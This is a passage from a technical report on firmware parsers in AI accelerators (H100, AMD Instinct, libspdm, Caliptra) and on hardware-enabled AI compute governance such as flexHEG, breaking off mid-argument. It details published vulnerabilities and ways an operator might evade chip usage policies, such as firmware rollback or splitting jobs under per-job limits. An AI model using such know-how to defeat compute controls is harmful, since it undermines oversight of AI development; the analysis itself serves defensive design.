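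Comparing parsers, as Apple did in 2020, catches only differences among the parsers compared. The fix Siguza describes left out two of the four parsers Siguza had listed. In Siguza's tests, one of those two always gave the same result as a parser that was compared, but the other could still have disagreed. Passing the checked result to every later stage is more reliable, because none of them has to interpret the bytes again. Using one library is not enough if it contains several readers, as Apple's DER library did. Fratric's fuzzing missed the flaw because he was looking for memory corruption, and hiding an entitlement doesn't corrupt memory. Giving the same altered files to each reader and comparing the entitlement lists they produced could have exposed it.

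## What AI accelerators already parse below the operating system

A data-centre accelerator contains several small processors, separate from the units that do the arithmetic for AI models. These processors run signed firmware, start before the accelerator can do useful work, and read files and messages from the host server. Accelerators therefore already have parsers in the same position as those that failed in PCs and servers, although accelerator makers publish much less about theirs.

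### The processors inside an NVIDIA H100

NVIDIA describes the security design of its H100 accelerator only in outline, and most of the firmware is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how the chip starts by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver and comparing the results with patents, talks and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. They were studying confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company running the server. Three processors do most of the security work:

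| Processor | Main job | What it verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts the chain of trust on the accelerator | The first program that the GSP runs |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Sets up and manages the accelerator | Its own main firmware, using that first program |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Probably switches on confidential computing and produces attestation reports | Commands and data from the host |

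On some boards, a separate Microchip controller authenticates the FSP's firmware, as does the FSP's own boot ROM. The GSP starts after the FSP, and SEC2 starts last. NVIDIA assigned attestation to the FSP in a talk but to SEC2 in its patents, so the division of work is uncertain. Gu and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. However, anyone reviewing the parsers would need to know which firmware reads which input.

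The GSP starts as follows:

1. The driver takes two firmware images from its own installation files and copies them into ordinary, unprotected memory on the server. It also calculates how much memory the firmware will need and records the sizes in a small data structure.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the address of the first image and the hashes, public keys and signatures needed to check it.
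3. The FSP copies the image, verifies its signature and allows it to run.
4. This first program reads the recorded sizes, sets aside memory on the accelerator, copies in the main firmware and verifies that too.
5. The GSP starts the main firmware.

The safe order is to copy an image before verifying it. If the FSP verified the image in the server's memory and then copied it, an attacker could swap the image between the two steps.

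But the FSP has to interpret the message from step 2 before it has verified anything. The driver calculates the sizes in step 4 on the machine, so NVIDIA can't have signed them in advance. If the firmware used these sizes without checking them, a false one could cause the same sort of overflow as a false picture width. Gu and colleagues report no such flaw, but outsiders can't easily rule one out while the firmware is closed.

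Because the images come with the driver, whoever installs the driver also chooses the firmware version. Unless the chip has rollback protection, an operator could install an older, flawed release.

### What the host can send

The main inputs on the H100 are:

| Input | Where it comes from | Signed by NVIDIA? |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware for the FSP and GSP | The board and the driver | Yes |
| Start-up message and memory sizes | Driver | No, because the driver writes them |
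| Setting that turns confidential computing on | Memory chip on the board | No, an administrator can change it |
| Management calls to the GSP | Driver | No, but session keys protect them in confidential-computing mode |
| Commands to SEC2 | Driver and other host software | No, but some carry a keyed checksum |
| Opening messages of an attestation session | Driver | No, and the two sides have not yet agreed any keys |

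A session key, like a signature, does not show that a command is well formed, so the accelerator's firmware still has to check every length and address in the command.

The assumed attacker also differs between confidential computing and chip governance. In NVIDIA's confidential computing design, the driver runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine and is trusted, while the attacker is whoever controls the server outside that virtual machine. If a policy limits how a customer or operator may use the chip, the party it is meant to restrain might also control the driver. Anything the driver sends, including the memory sizes, would then be potentially hostile input.

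Confidential computing reduces what the server outside the virtual machine can read from the GPU. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4,194,304 four-byte positions in the 16 MB region through which a server reaches the H100's control registers. About 333,000 positions (7.94%) returned a value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 did with confidential computing on. NVIDIA has not published what most of the registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why those still readable need to be accessible. They tested only reading, so the count doesn't show how many registers a server can still change.

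### Malformed commands to AMD's Secure Processor

AMD's equivalent is the Secure Processor, a small core that checks boot code on the company's server processors. AMD's Instinct AI accelerators also have one, and the company's security bulletins give some idea of what it reads.

In its May bulletin on graphics and data-centre products, AMD (2026) lists 21 flaws, 16 of which it found itself. Several concern firmware on Instinct accelerators:

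| Flaw | Severity | Models | What could go wrong | Was input parsing at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-31317 | 8.8 | MI210, MI250 | Attacker reads or writes protected memory through the Secure Processor | Not stated |
| CVE-2022-23817 | 7.3 | MI210, MI250 | Malicious program on the Secure Processor reaches its operating system's memory | Not stated |
| CVE-2025-66664 | 4.6 | MI210, MI250, MI300A, MI300X, MI308X, MI325X | Secure Processor reads outside a buffer | Yes, a malformed command |
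| CVE-2025-66660 | 1.8 | The same six | Secure Processor sets up shared memory wrongly | Yes, a malformed command |
| CVE-2026-0428 | 1.8 | MI300A, MI300X, MI308X, MI325X | Invalid data reaches another part of the chip | Yes, a malformed command |
| CVE-2024-21950 | 1.8 | MI300A, MI300X, MI308X, MI325X | Management firmware reads outside its permitted memory | Not stated |

The three malformed commands belong to a feature that lets several virtual machines share one accelerator. They go to a driver inside the Secure Processor, and the driver did not check their parameters well enough. The command in CVE-2025-66664 appears from its name to make the Secure Processor load firmware for the graphics hardware.

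These scores are low partly because an attacker needs high privileges on the machine, which an operator under a policy would already have. The scores also measure harm to the accelerator's owner and users, so they don't measure how useful a flaw would be for evading a policy. Still, the only stated memory error among the three is a read, and AMD mentions a possible leak or crash, not control of the processor. The bulletin gives only vague causes for the more serious flaws in the table.

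AMD plans no fix for CVE-2024-21950 because the faulty code is in boot firmware that is permanently locked at the factory. AMD says this firmware holds no accelerator data that an attacker could expose. Accelerators therefore already share a problem with NXP's boot ROM, since faulty code can't be patched after manufacture, although this case is far less dangerous.

Fixes for the others arrived at different times. AMD released its fix for CVE-2025-66664 on the MI300X on 20 December 2024, but didn't release one for the MI210 and MI250 until 16 September 2025. AMD published the bulletin on 12 May 2026. During the nine months between the two fixes, anyone who compared the old and new MI300X firmware could have looked for the flaw in the MI210 and MI250.

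### The boot-loader overflow CVE-2025-29951

In February 2026 AMD disclosed a buffer overflow in the Secure Processor's bootloader that could let an attacker run their own code there. Muyan Shen of the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-29951* (2026) gives it a severity score of 7.3 and classes it as a stack overflow, the same type as the 2018 flaw in AMD's firmware TPM. An attacker needs local access and only low privileges, but the attack is difficult, and the record lists no known exploitation.

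Neither GCVE nor the bulletin from AMD (2026) identifies the data that overflowed the buffer. From the public description, it could have been a field in a firmware image, which would make this a parser flaw, or a parameter in a call from other software.

The affected products are the Athlon 3000 mobile series and three ranges of embedded processors, none of which are accelerators. AMD sent fixes to computer makers between 9 October and 16 December 2025. The flaw is relevant to accelerators mainly because AMD uses Secure Processors in them too, but this doesn't show that the firmware in its Instinct accelerators shares the faulty code.

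Two other flaws in the same bulletin more clearly involve unchecked input. In CVE-2025-48515, the bootloader did not check parameters properly, so an attacker able to rewrite the flash chip could overwrite memory and perhaps run code. CVE-2025-29949 was a similar failure in an old recovery mode, and its likely result was a crash. NXP's chips also had weaknesses in their recovery modes.

Some flaws in security processors don't involve parsing. In a separate bulletin on its EPYC server processors, AMD (2026) describes a missing lock on some hardware registers, CVE-2025-61972, that could let an administrator run code in the Secure Processor. This affects accelerators indirectly, because NVIDIA's confidential computing requires a protected virtual machine on the main processor, and a breach there can expose the accelerator's work too.

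### How SPDM attestation works

Attestation means proving to a remote party what firmware a device is running. Servers and their components usually do this using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry standards group DMTF. DMTF dates version 1.4 to 25 May 2025, and ISO/IEC (2026) has adopted SPDM as an international standard.

The party that asks is the requester, and the device that answers is the responder. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) and Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, describe an exchange that runs roughly like this:

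1. The requester asks which versions of SPDM the device supports.
2. The two sides exchange lists of their capabilities and agree on cryptographic algorithms.
3. The requester can ask for the device's certificates, challenge it to prove its identity, and request measurements, which are usually hashes of its firmware and settings.
4. To open an encrypted session, each side sends a temporary public key and a random number. The device signs the transcript, a record of the messages so far.
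5. Both sides confirm that they have derived the same keys. If the device requires it, the requester also signs the transcript to prove its own identity.

On the H100, the driver is the requester and the GSP is the responder. They derive 44 keys from their shared secret: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the engines that copy data.

A program in the customer's virtual machine then checks the accelerator. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the accelerator and three from the driver, and replaces the root certificate with its own trusted copy in case the driver is compromised. After checking the chain, it requests a signed report with 64 records, each with a size field and a hash. It compares the hashes with lists of approved values that NVIDIA publishes in signed files.

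Most of the complicated parsing in this procedure happens outside the accelerator. The checking program reads the certificates, the report and NVIDIA's files, while the accelerator mainly sends data. If the accelerator also has to authenticate the requester, it may have to parse the requester's certificates, with the risks that X.509 brought to boot ROMs. A chip that accepted instructions only from a regulator would need a way to recognise the regulator, and certificates are the obvious one.

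### Published flaws in libspdm

libspdm is DMTF's open-source implementation of SPDM. Yao and Bellock (2025), in *libspdm*, trace it to a trial project that Yao, an Intel engineer, began in 2020 as an addition to EDK II. The core is written in C. Its developers use fuzzing, static analysis and formal verification (checking properties of the code mathematically). Intel and NVIDIA have also tried to attack it. EDK II and NVIDIA's open-source driver both use the library.

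It has three published CVEs:

| Flaw | Severity | What went wrong | Is it a parsing flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-31127 | Critical | Device let a requester start a session by one method and finish it by another | No |
| CVE-2023-32690 | Medium | Requester used a number from the device without checking its range | Closest of the three |
| CVE-2026-61810 | Medium | Rules for the signed transcript did not fully cover fields added in SPDM 1.4 | No, it concerns what the transcript covers |

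The first flaw was in how devices kept track of the messages exchanged while opening a session. It affected devices that could open one with either certificates or a pre-installed secret key. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-31127*, an attacker could begin with the certificate method, send the closing message of the secret-key method, and bypass the device's check on the requester's identity.

Cremers and his colleagues found the attack with software that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for ways to break it. In earlier work they had split SPDM into four models and proved important security properties of each. The attack appeared when they combined the main methods in one model. As with the Windows settings in Baton Drop, the vulnerability came from combining parts that were safe separately. The attack worked against an implementation in Rust as well as the one in C, so using a memory-safe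 language did not prevent it.

According to the vulnerability record, the SPDM specification does not contain the flaw. Cremers and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the specification, because version 1.2 described the messages without specifying exactly what order they could come in. DMTF changed both the library and the specification.

The second, simpler flaw involves the exponent a device sends to tell the requester how long its cryptographic operations may take. An exponent of 20, for example, means 2^20 microseconds, or about one second. The largest power of two that fits in a 64-bit variable is 2^63, but libspdm did not reject larger exponents, and C does not define the result of shifting a 64-bit value that far. NVD's *CVE-2023-32690* (2023) recommends that requesters without the patch break off contact if the exponent is 64 or more. This flaw would help a malicious accelerator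 attack its host, not the reverse.

Three CVEs in about five years is a good record compared with GRUB's, and none of them is the kind of buffer overflow that recurs in bootloaders. The library is much smaller in scope than GRUB, and its developers have tested it in ways that nobody seems to have tried on the firmware logo parsers. However, this record covers only the shared library, and a chip maker can write its own responder.

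### Caliptra

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA designed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into their products. A root of trust is the component on which a chip's other security checks depend. Caliptra's boot ROM and firmware are written mainly in Rust.

Caliptra's firmware begins with an image manifest, which holds public keys, signatures and a short table of the programs that follow. Its fields have fixed positions, so the ROM can find a signature without following nested lengths, as it would have to in DER. It still has to check the offsets and sizes in the table. The ROM compares a hash of the manufacturer's keys with a value in the chip's fuses, then checks the signatures and the hash of each program.

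A second file, the authorization manifest, is a signed list of approved firmware images for other parts of the chip, with their hashes. Before starting an image, another processor on the chip can query Caliptra to check whether the image is on the list. This is close to a policy, since a signed file determines what may run. But the manifest can only identify particular pieces of firmware, so it cannot express a limit on the size of a training run or on how many chips may work together.

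Caliptra also has to produce X.509 certificates for attestation. Its developers generate DER templates for them when they build the firmware. The chip copies its public key, serial number and measurements into known positions in a template, then signs the result. The chip therefore doesn't need a general certificate encoder, but whoever checks the certificate still needs a parser.

### Intel On Demand

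Intel On Demand is the closest thing to a policy blob that has reached ordinary servers. Intel introduced it in 2023 with its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processors. Some of these chips shipped with features disabled, including accelerators for compression and encryption, and customers could buy a licence to turn them on.

An administrator uses a driver to pass two files to the processor, a certificate for the key that will verify licences and the licence itself, which names the features to activate. The processor authenticates both files and keeps them in permanent storage, and the features become available after a full restart. Software can also read a signed record of which licences the processor holds.

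So a mass-produced processor can accept a signed file after sale that changes what the processor allows. The comparison with a usage policy is weaker, though, because the incentives differ. A customer who has paid for a feature wants the licence, since the feature stays off without it. An operator would rather avoid a new restriction, and could choose not to install the policy file unless the chip stopped working without a current one.

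On Demand also requires little of its parser, which only has to identify which features to switch on. A policy about AI training would need numbers, conditions and probably dates, giving the parser more to misread.

### Usage policies on accelerators in late 2026

No accelerator on sale in late 2026 is publicly known to accept a signed policy file that sets out which AI workloads it may run. The H100 inputs that Gu and colleagues describe include no such file. Their study can't rule one out on newer chips, and closed firmware could contain functions that its maker has not announced. The flexHEG proposal would add a separate guarantee processor to enforce such policies.

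Accelerators already have some of the parts that signed policies would need. They verify signed firmware, hold secret keys that identify them, and can report what they are running. The libspdm developers plan to implement DMTF's Authorization specification, which covers who may give a device certain commands. That would help a chip check whether a sender is allowed to give it a policy, but somebody would still have to design the policy format and write its parser.

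A manufacturer can also restrict a chip without a policy file by building the limit into the firmware it signs. The chip then has no extra format to parse, but every change to the limit requires a new firmware release, which the operator has to install.

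## Parser designs that prevent these flaws, and their limits

A chip that accepts policy files after sale needs a parser to read them. Known design methods would have prevented most of the flaws in bootloaders, logo readers and boot ROMs, but no single method prevents every kind of flaw.

### Verifying the whole file first

The safest order is to check a signature over the whole file, treated as plain bytes, before any code interprets the contents. Suppose, as an invented example, that a device accepts files with this layout:

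| Position in the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Bytes 0–3 | Format number |
| Bytes 4–7 | Length of the body |
| Bytes 8–71 | Signature |
| Byte 72 onwards | Body |

The device would handle a file as follows:

1. It copies the first 72 bytes into its own protected memory and refuses any format number it does not know.
2. It refuses the file if the stated body length is more than 65,536 bytes.
3. It copies that many bytes into a 65,536-byte buffer that it reserved in advance.
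4. It checks the signature over the format number, the length and the body. The public key and the signature method are part of its own code.
5. It passes the copy it has just verified to the parser.

Before step 4, the device has interpreted two numbers and done no arithmetic that could wrap around. It doesn't have to read a certificate, follow nested lengths or search for a marker. NXP's boot ROM, by contrast, parsed an entire certificate at this stage. Caliptra's image manifest, which has its keys and signatures at fixed positions, comes close to this layout.

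The device still needs code to fetch the file, such as a filesystem reader or a network stack. A flaw in that code is as dangerous as before, unless a separate processor fetches the file and leaves it in an agreed area of memory. Some inputs, such as the memory sizes that NVIDIA's driver calculates on each machine, also can't be signed in advance.

Verifying a file's signature before parsing it limits who can reach the parser, but does not fix the parser's flaws. To exploit one, an attacker would need the signing key or a genuine signed file that happens to trigger the flaw. Verifying first also does not prevent genuine files from being misinterpreted, as happened with the Windows supplemental policies.

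Existing software can be hard to rearrange in this way. OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, used to parse a client's public key before checking whether the server allowed that type of key. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning*, reports that this exposed roughly 4,500 lines of experimental code for ML-DSA-44 keys to anyone who could connect, even on servers whose administrators had excluded that signature method.

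Anthropic's model Claude found the problem, and OpenSSH's *release 10.5* moved the check ahead of the parsing. Claude then found two gaps in the fix. One let a client state one key type and send another, and the other was in how OpenSSH processed certificates. Checking a label before parsing helps only if the parser then rejects any data that doesn't match the label.

### Formats with one form per value

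A simpler format needs less parsing code. If a policy file always has a 4-byte chip limit at byte 16, the parser reads those four bytes and doesn't have to handle a length field, which could be wrong. But adding a field requires a new format number, and older devices can't read the new files.

Certificates are much harder to parse. *Systematic Parsing of X.509* (2018) describes their format as at least context-sensitive, which means the correct way to read one part can depend on the contents of another. Most tools that generate parsers from a grammar can't handle such formats.

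A format can also be strict about how it encodes each value. CBOR, a binary counterpart of the JSON text format, normally allows several encodings. It can store the number 10 in five ways:

| Bytes | Where the number is |
|---|---|
| 0a | In the first byte |
| 18 0a | In one extra byte |
| 19 00 0a | In two extra bytes |
| 1a 00 00 00 0a | In four extra bytes |
| 1b 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 0a | In eight extra bytes |

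CBOR files can also contain maps, which are lists of names with values. A map with three entries can be written in six orders, all with the same meaning. Deterministically encoded CBOR, a strict version, permits only the shortest form of each number and one order of entries.

Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, that a careless program may accept a map that contains the same name twice. If a policy listed a chip limit of 8 and later a chip limit of 8,000, one program might use the first entry and another the last. Sorting the entries puts duplicates next to each other, where a parser can easily detect them.

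Williams argues in *OpenSSL needs an ASN.1 compiler* that nobody would have needed DER, a strict encoding, if programs had kept the original bytes of signed structures. Without those bytes, a program has to encode a decoded certificate again to check its signature, and the check fails unless the result is identical to the original.

Williams is right about signature checks, but a strict encoding is still useful when a device blocks revoked files by their hash. If the signature covers only the body, an attacker could re-encode the unsigned wrapper around it, changing the file's hash without invalidating the signature.

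Formats with strict encodings are hard to extend. An older 5G phone, for example, has to skip fields that a newer network has added to a message. If the phone re-encodes the message, those fields are missing and the bytes no longer match the original.

In *VUPER*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) address this in a parser for the compact ASN.1 encoding that mobile networks use. They prove a strict one-to-one match for messages without unknown fields, but for other messages they prove only that the parser's result can be encoded again. They compared 11 other parsers with theirs and found 20 types of inconsistency, including out-of-range values and values that the parser had corrupted. They also built four attacks on two widely used open-source programs for mobile networks. In one attack, a misread message led to the wrong settings for cryptographic keys.

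### Memory-safe languages

A program in a memory-safe language such as Rust checks that each access falls within the memory it set aside. In the earlier picture example, a wrapped calculation made the parser reserve 0 bytes. A Rust version would fail this check when it tried to write the first pixel, and the program would crash before the attacker could take control of the machine.

Rust's bounds check catches an out-of-bounds write but does not correct the arithmetic that caused it. In an ordinary release build, Rust lets a multiplication wrap around silently unless the developers turn on overflow checks. Converting a 32-bit number to 16 bits with Rust's `as` operator also turns 65,538 into 2, which is the error in shim's revocation check. Firmware in Rust usually contains some code marked "unsafe", because it has to access hardware in ways the compiler can't check.

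Crashes are also more serious at boot than on a desktop. If the malformed file is in storage, the device will read it at every restart and stop at the same point, as the Lenovo laptop did with Binarly's malformed logo. A parser can instead report an error and let the firmware continue without the file. That is fine for a logo, but a device that continued without its restrictions file would repeat the mistake behind Baton Drop. Continuing to enforce the last valid file would be safer.

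*ParsEval* (2024), a comparison of certificate parsers, lists six example vulnerabilities from 2020 to 2023. Two were out-of-bounds reads in C libraries. Another two were in the standard library of Go, a memory-safe language. Memory safety limited the damage, but in both cases a hostile certificate could still crash a program. Memory safety also does not prevent endless loops like the ones in PixieFail.

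Firmware developers have adopted these languages mainly for new components, such as Caliptra. Google announced in 2023 that it had replaced the U-Boot-based firmware that starts Android's protected virtual machines with a version written in Rust. Microsoft backs Patina, a project to write the core of UEFI's driver phase in Rust. NVIDIA has written some of its security firmware in SPARK, a language whose tools can prove that a program contains no overflows. GRUB, shim and most of EDK II are still written in C, so a machine with a memory-safe root of trust can still start a bootloader that is not memory-safe.

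### Generating a parser with proofs

Testing can cover only some of a parser's possible inputs, because even a 1,000-byte file has 256^1000 possible contents. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input.

Ramananandro, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2019), in *EverParse*, present a tool from Microsoft Research and its partners that generates parsers along with such proofs. It works roughly like this:

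1. A developer describes the format, for example a 2-byte length followed by that many bytes.
2. EverParse assembles a parser from small components that its developers have already proved correct. One component might read a number, and another might read two items in a row.
3. F*, a programming language that can also check proofs, confirms that the assembled parser has the required properties.
4. A translator converts the code to C, and the developer compiles it into a larger program.

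The proofs cover three properties. The first is memory safety, which means no input can make the parser read or write outside its memory or use memory it has released.

The other two properties can be written as short equations. Let s(v) be the bytes that encode a value v, and let p(b) be the value that the parser extracts from bytes b. Correctness means that parsing reverses encoding:

p(s(v)) = v

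Non-malleability means that each value has only one encoding. If the parser accepts two inputs, b₁ and b₂, then:

if p(b₁) = p(b₂), then b₁ = b₂

The second equation rules out the spare bytes and overlong lengths that let forgers attack RSA signatures.

Proving these properties from scratch for every new format would take too long, but the components let developers reuse proofs. If two components each allow only one encoding per value, the component that runs them in sequence does too, and its developers have to prove this only once.

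The guarantee still depends on F*, the translator, the C compiler and the format description being free of errors that could undermine it. The firmware also has to call the parser correctly. If it passes a 100-byte buffer but gives the length as 1,000, the parser may read past the end of the buffer, because the proof assumes the length is accurate.

### Results from boot code, certificates and CBOR

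Developers have applied this approach to boot code. DICE is an industry standard for measured boot, in which each stage measures the next program and derives secrets from the result. In *DICE*, Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) wrote a verified version of the standard in F*, translated it to C and installed it in a microcontroller's boot firmware. Its code size and boot time were about the same as those of an existing unverified version.

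According to the project's slides, *DICE⋆*, the proofs for DICE* cover memory safety and also show that the code derives keys and certificates as the standard requires, does not leak secrets through its outputs, and resists certain timing attacks. The certificate library covers only a subset of X.509, as Mihalcea notes in a talk on DICE. It mainly creates certificates, which is easier than reading ones that an attacker may have written.

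Verified certificate parsers have been harder to bring to firmware. *ASN1★* (Ni, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2022) presents a verified parser for DER and a proof that DER gives each value exactly one encoding, but the parser is generated as OCaml code. ARMOR, a 2024 project by Debnath and colleagues, produced a verified checker for X.509 certificate chains, which is generated as Haskell code. Both languages need a runtime system to manage memory, and a boot ROM rarely has room for one.

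The CBOR work by Ramananandro and colleagues is better suited to firmware because it generates C and safe Rust. It extends EverParse to nested data and to CDDL, a language for describing what a particular kind of CBOR file may contain. The three main components total about 69,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs, which a large server can check in under an hour. The team compared the generated C code with two unverified libraries:

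| Task | Verified code | QCBOR | TinyCBOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and read a record of eight numbers | 3.33 µs | 1.91 µs | 3.78 µs |
| Look up a name in a map of 8,000 entries | 138 µs | 282 µs | 306 µs |
| Check 100 MB of nested lists | 2.67 s | 2.92 s | 2.68 s |
| Read the same lists after checking them | 4.92 s | 2.91 s | 2.68 s |

The verified code was fastest at map lookups, partly because it had already checked that the entries were in order and could stop searching early. It was slowest at reading nested lists, because it went over each inner list again to find the next one. A boot chain reads a few small files, so these differences would hardly matter. VUPER, by contrast, is about four times slower than C libraries, and its developers intend it mainly as a reference for testing other parsers.

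The team also built verified code for COSE, a standard for signing CBOR data. COSE puts the signature inside a CBOR structure, so a device has to parse that structure before it can verify the signature. The parser that handles these unverified bytes is part of the proved code. A further proof shows that the verification function releases the contents only if the signature is valid. Parsing took 2.4 µs, while verifying a signature took 57 to 97 µs, depending on the cryptographic library.

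The proofs did not cover stack use or errors in the format description. F* could not express how much stack memory the code uses, so the team relied on an informal argument that the parser uses loops and never calls itself. The published CDDL description of COSE disagreed with the standard's text in two places, one of which allowed two header fields to appear together although the text forbids it. The team corrected the description before generating the code. Otherwise, they could have proved a parser correct even though it accepted files that the standard prohibits.

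### Containing a parser or removing it

When developers can't make a parser trustworthy, they can limit the damage it can do. OpenSSH 10.0 moved the code that handles logins into a separate program with its own memory. An attacker who corrupts that program's memory before logging in can't directly overwrite the memory of the code that handles the rest of the connection.

Firmware could contain a logo decoder in the same way, letting it only read the image file and write the finished pixels to a set area of memory. This requires hardware that can separate programs from one another, and firmware developers have to set up that separation early in the boot process.

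Containment also works better for some parsers than for others. An attacker who controls a contained logo decoder can display the wrong picture, but one who controls a contained policy parser could report a limit of 8,000 chips when the file specifies 8, and the rest of the firmware would enforce the false limit.

Removing a parser is simpler if nobody needs it, as when Debian dropped two filesystem readers from GRUB. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026), which describes an attempt to find such unnecessary exposure automatically. Rohlf argues that fixing one vulnerability at a time scales poorly, because developers learn nothing from a fix about the flaws that remain. If developers make code unreachable, attackers can't exploit any of its flaws, including undiscovered ones.

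In *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*, Constantin (2026) describes how Claude examined 25 open-source projects totalling more than five million lines of code. Claude listed over 17,000 configuration options and identified 3,842 that affected a security control. It looked for three things: code that attackers could reach by default even though no default feature needed it, combinations of settings that weakened protection, and complex code that ran before a security check.

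Eleven of the projects were supposed to restrict features to users who had logged in. All eleven had code that anyone could reach without logging in. The main counts were:

| Finding | Projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All reported issues | All 25 | 493 |
| Features reachable before login without good reason | The 11 with logins | 93 |
| Places where code ran or saved data before login | The 11 with logins | 37 |
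| Combinations of settings that silently weakened a login control | The 11 with logins | 61 |
| Security-sensitive combinations accepted without a warning | All 25 | 162 |
| Those that silently switched off a security control | All 25 | 94 |

In one project, an administrator could require every client to present a certificate. A second setting, meant only to delay the check, cancelled it, so the server accepted any client. The conflict had been in the code for 21 years. This is the same kind of error as Baton Drop.

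Pogorelec reports Anthropic's statement that the code exposed before login was not immediately exploitable by itself, so the 493 issues are not 493 ways to break in. The projects were online services and private tools, so the counts don't show how common the problem is in firmware. But every project with a login had the problem, which suggests that developers often don't know which of their code an attacker can reach.

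Constantin quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who called attack surface reduction "the one thing that reliably works". Deleting code is reliable, but the gaps in OpenSSH's first fix suggest that putting a check in front of it works only if the check covers every route to the code.

### When a correct parser reads a bad rule

A policy can fail even if its parser has been proved correct, because the rule itself may be flawed. Suppose a policy limits each job to 1,000 chips, and an operator starts five 1,000-chip jobs that exchange their results. The parser reads the limit correctly every time, but the operator still trains one model on 5,000 chips.

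Proving that a parser follows the file format would also not have prevented most of the earlier meaning errors. A proved parser would have read the attacker's table in Supermicro's firmware accurately. The older Windows boot managers skipped conditions they did not recognise, just as a 5G phone has to skip unfamiliar fields. The main exception is disagreement between parsers. If every part of Apple's system had used the same proved parser, and that parser allowed exactly two items per entitlement, the hidden entry would have made the file invalid.

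Proofs can cover more than the format, as the COSE verification function shows. A chip maker could try to prove that no policy file can raise a chip's limit above a built-in maximum. Such a proof would cover every combination of settings, including those that nobody thought to test. But somebody has to choose which property to prove, and that property may not capture what the policy's author wanted. For example, if the maximum applied to each job separately, the operator with five jobs would not break any rule.

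## Whether signed policy files would bring the flaw to AI accelerators

No accelerator known to be on sale has a policy parser to test, so a judgement has to rest on published designs. The most detailed is flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part report on it, published in April 2025.

### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor between the chip and everything outside it. It can inspect the data and instructions that pass in and out, sign statements about what the chip has done, and stop the chip if it breaks a rule. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the chip and the guarantee processor. If its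 sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys and may also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

The aim is to let rival states or companies prove that they are keeping an agreement without showing each other their work. A chip could certify that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, or refuse to exceed that amount. Other rules could restrict where a chip operates or require safety tests during training. Since nobody knows which rules governments will want in five years, the chip has to accept new rules after it ships.

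The designers have considered several ways of approving new rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a vote in which k of n named parties must sign, for example three out of five. For agreements between states, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) concentrates on requiring every approver to sign, because a majority could otherwise write rules against one state. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who first proposed these guarantees, calls for much faster updates so that governments could respond to an AI emergency.

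| Source | Who approves a change | How often devices update |
|---|---|---|
| Petrie and colleagues | Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states | About every three months, adjustable |
| Petrie and Aarne | k of n parties, with more signatures for bigger changes | Depends on how long a licence lasts |
| Aarne and Petrie | Every approver, though a majority could extend the current rules | About every three months, perhaps monthly at first |
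| Dalrymple | A quorum that can vote to change its own membership | Perhaps every ten minutes |

A device that enforces rules would not leave updating to its owner. When its current rules expired, it would lock down or fall back to restrictive baseline rules.

The proposal is far from a product. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention a proof of concept that costs less than $5,000 per unit and does not try to meet all the security requirements. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take four more years to spread widely. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes enforcement mechanisms as still largely policy proposals. Designers therefore still have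 time to choose a file format.

### What the designs say about policy files

In the simplest version of flexHEG, the rules are part of the guarantee processor's own code, so changing them means updating the firmware, and there is no separate policy file. But Petrie and Aarne also describe two smaller files. A parameter file would hold values that the rules use, and a smaller majority could change it as long as the values stayed within a set range. A licence, which the chip would need at regular intervals to keep running, would state the oldest firmware version allowed.

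They also give pseudocode for checking approvals. The function receives the new firmware as plain bytes, a list of signatures with the signers' names, the public keys of the authorised signers, and the number k. It hashes the firmware, skips unknown and repeated signers, and accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. This order is good because nothing interprets the firmware until the signatures pass. However, the pseudocode leaves out an earlier step. On a real device, other code would first have to extract the list of signatures from an unverified file.

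The designs also do not specify how the parameter file and the licence would encode their values, or what a device should do with a field it does not recognise. An essay from IFP, a US think tank, proposes a three-year development programme costing about $30 million. The essay requires the firmware and rules to be updatable, but does not discuss how to write the rules down. Such gaps are normal in an early proposal, but the security of many boot chains has depended on details of this kind.

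Some controls give the chip very little to parse. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit produces a random number and accepts a licence only if it contains a valid signature for that number. The public key for checking the signature is built into the circuit. A valid licence adds to a usage allowance, each operation reduces the allowance by one, and the circuit stops working at zero. However, the licence can't be used to treat a large training run differently from any other job.

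### Four premises

The argument that policy files would bring the boot-chain flaw to AI chips has four premises:

1. Privileged code must interpret the policy.
2. Somebody hostile can influence what that code reads.
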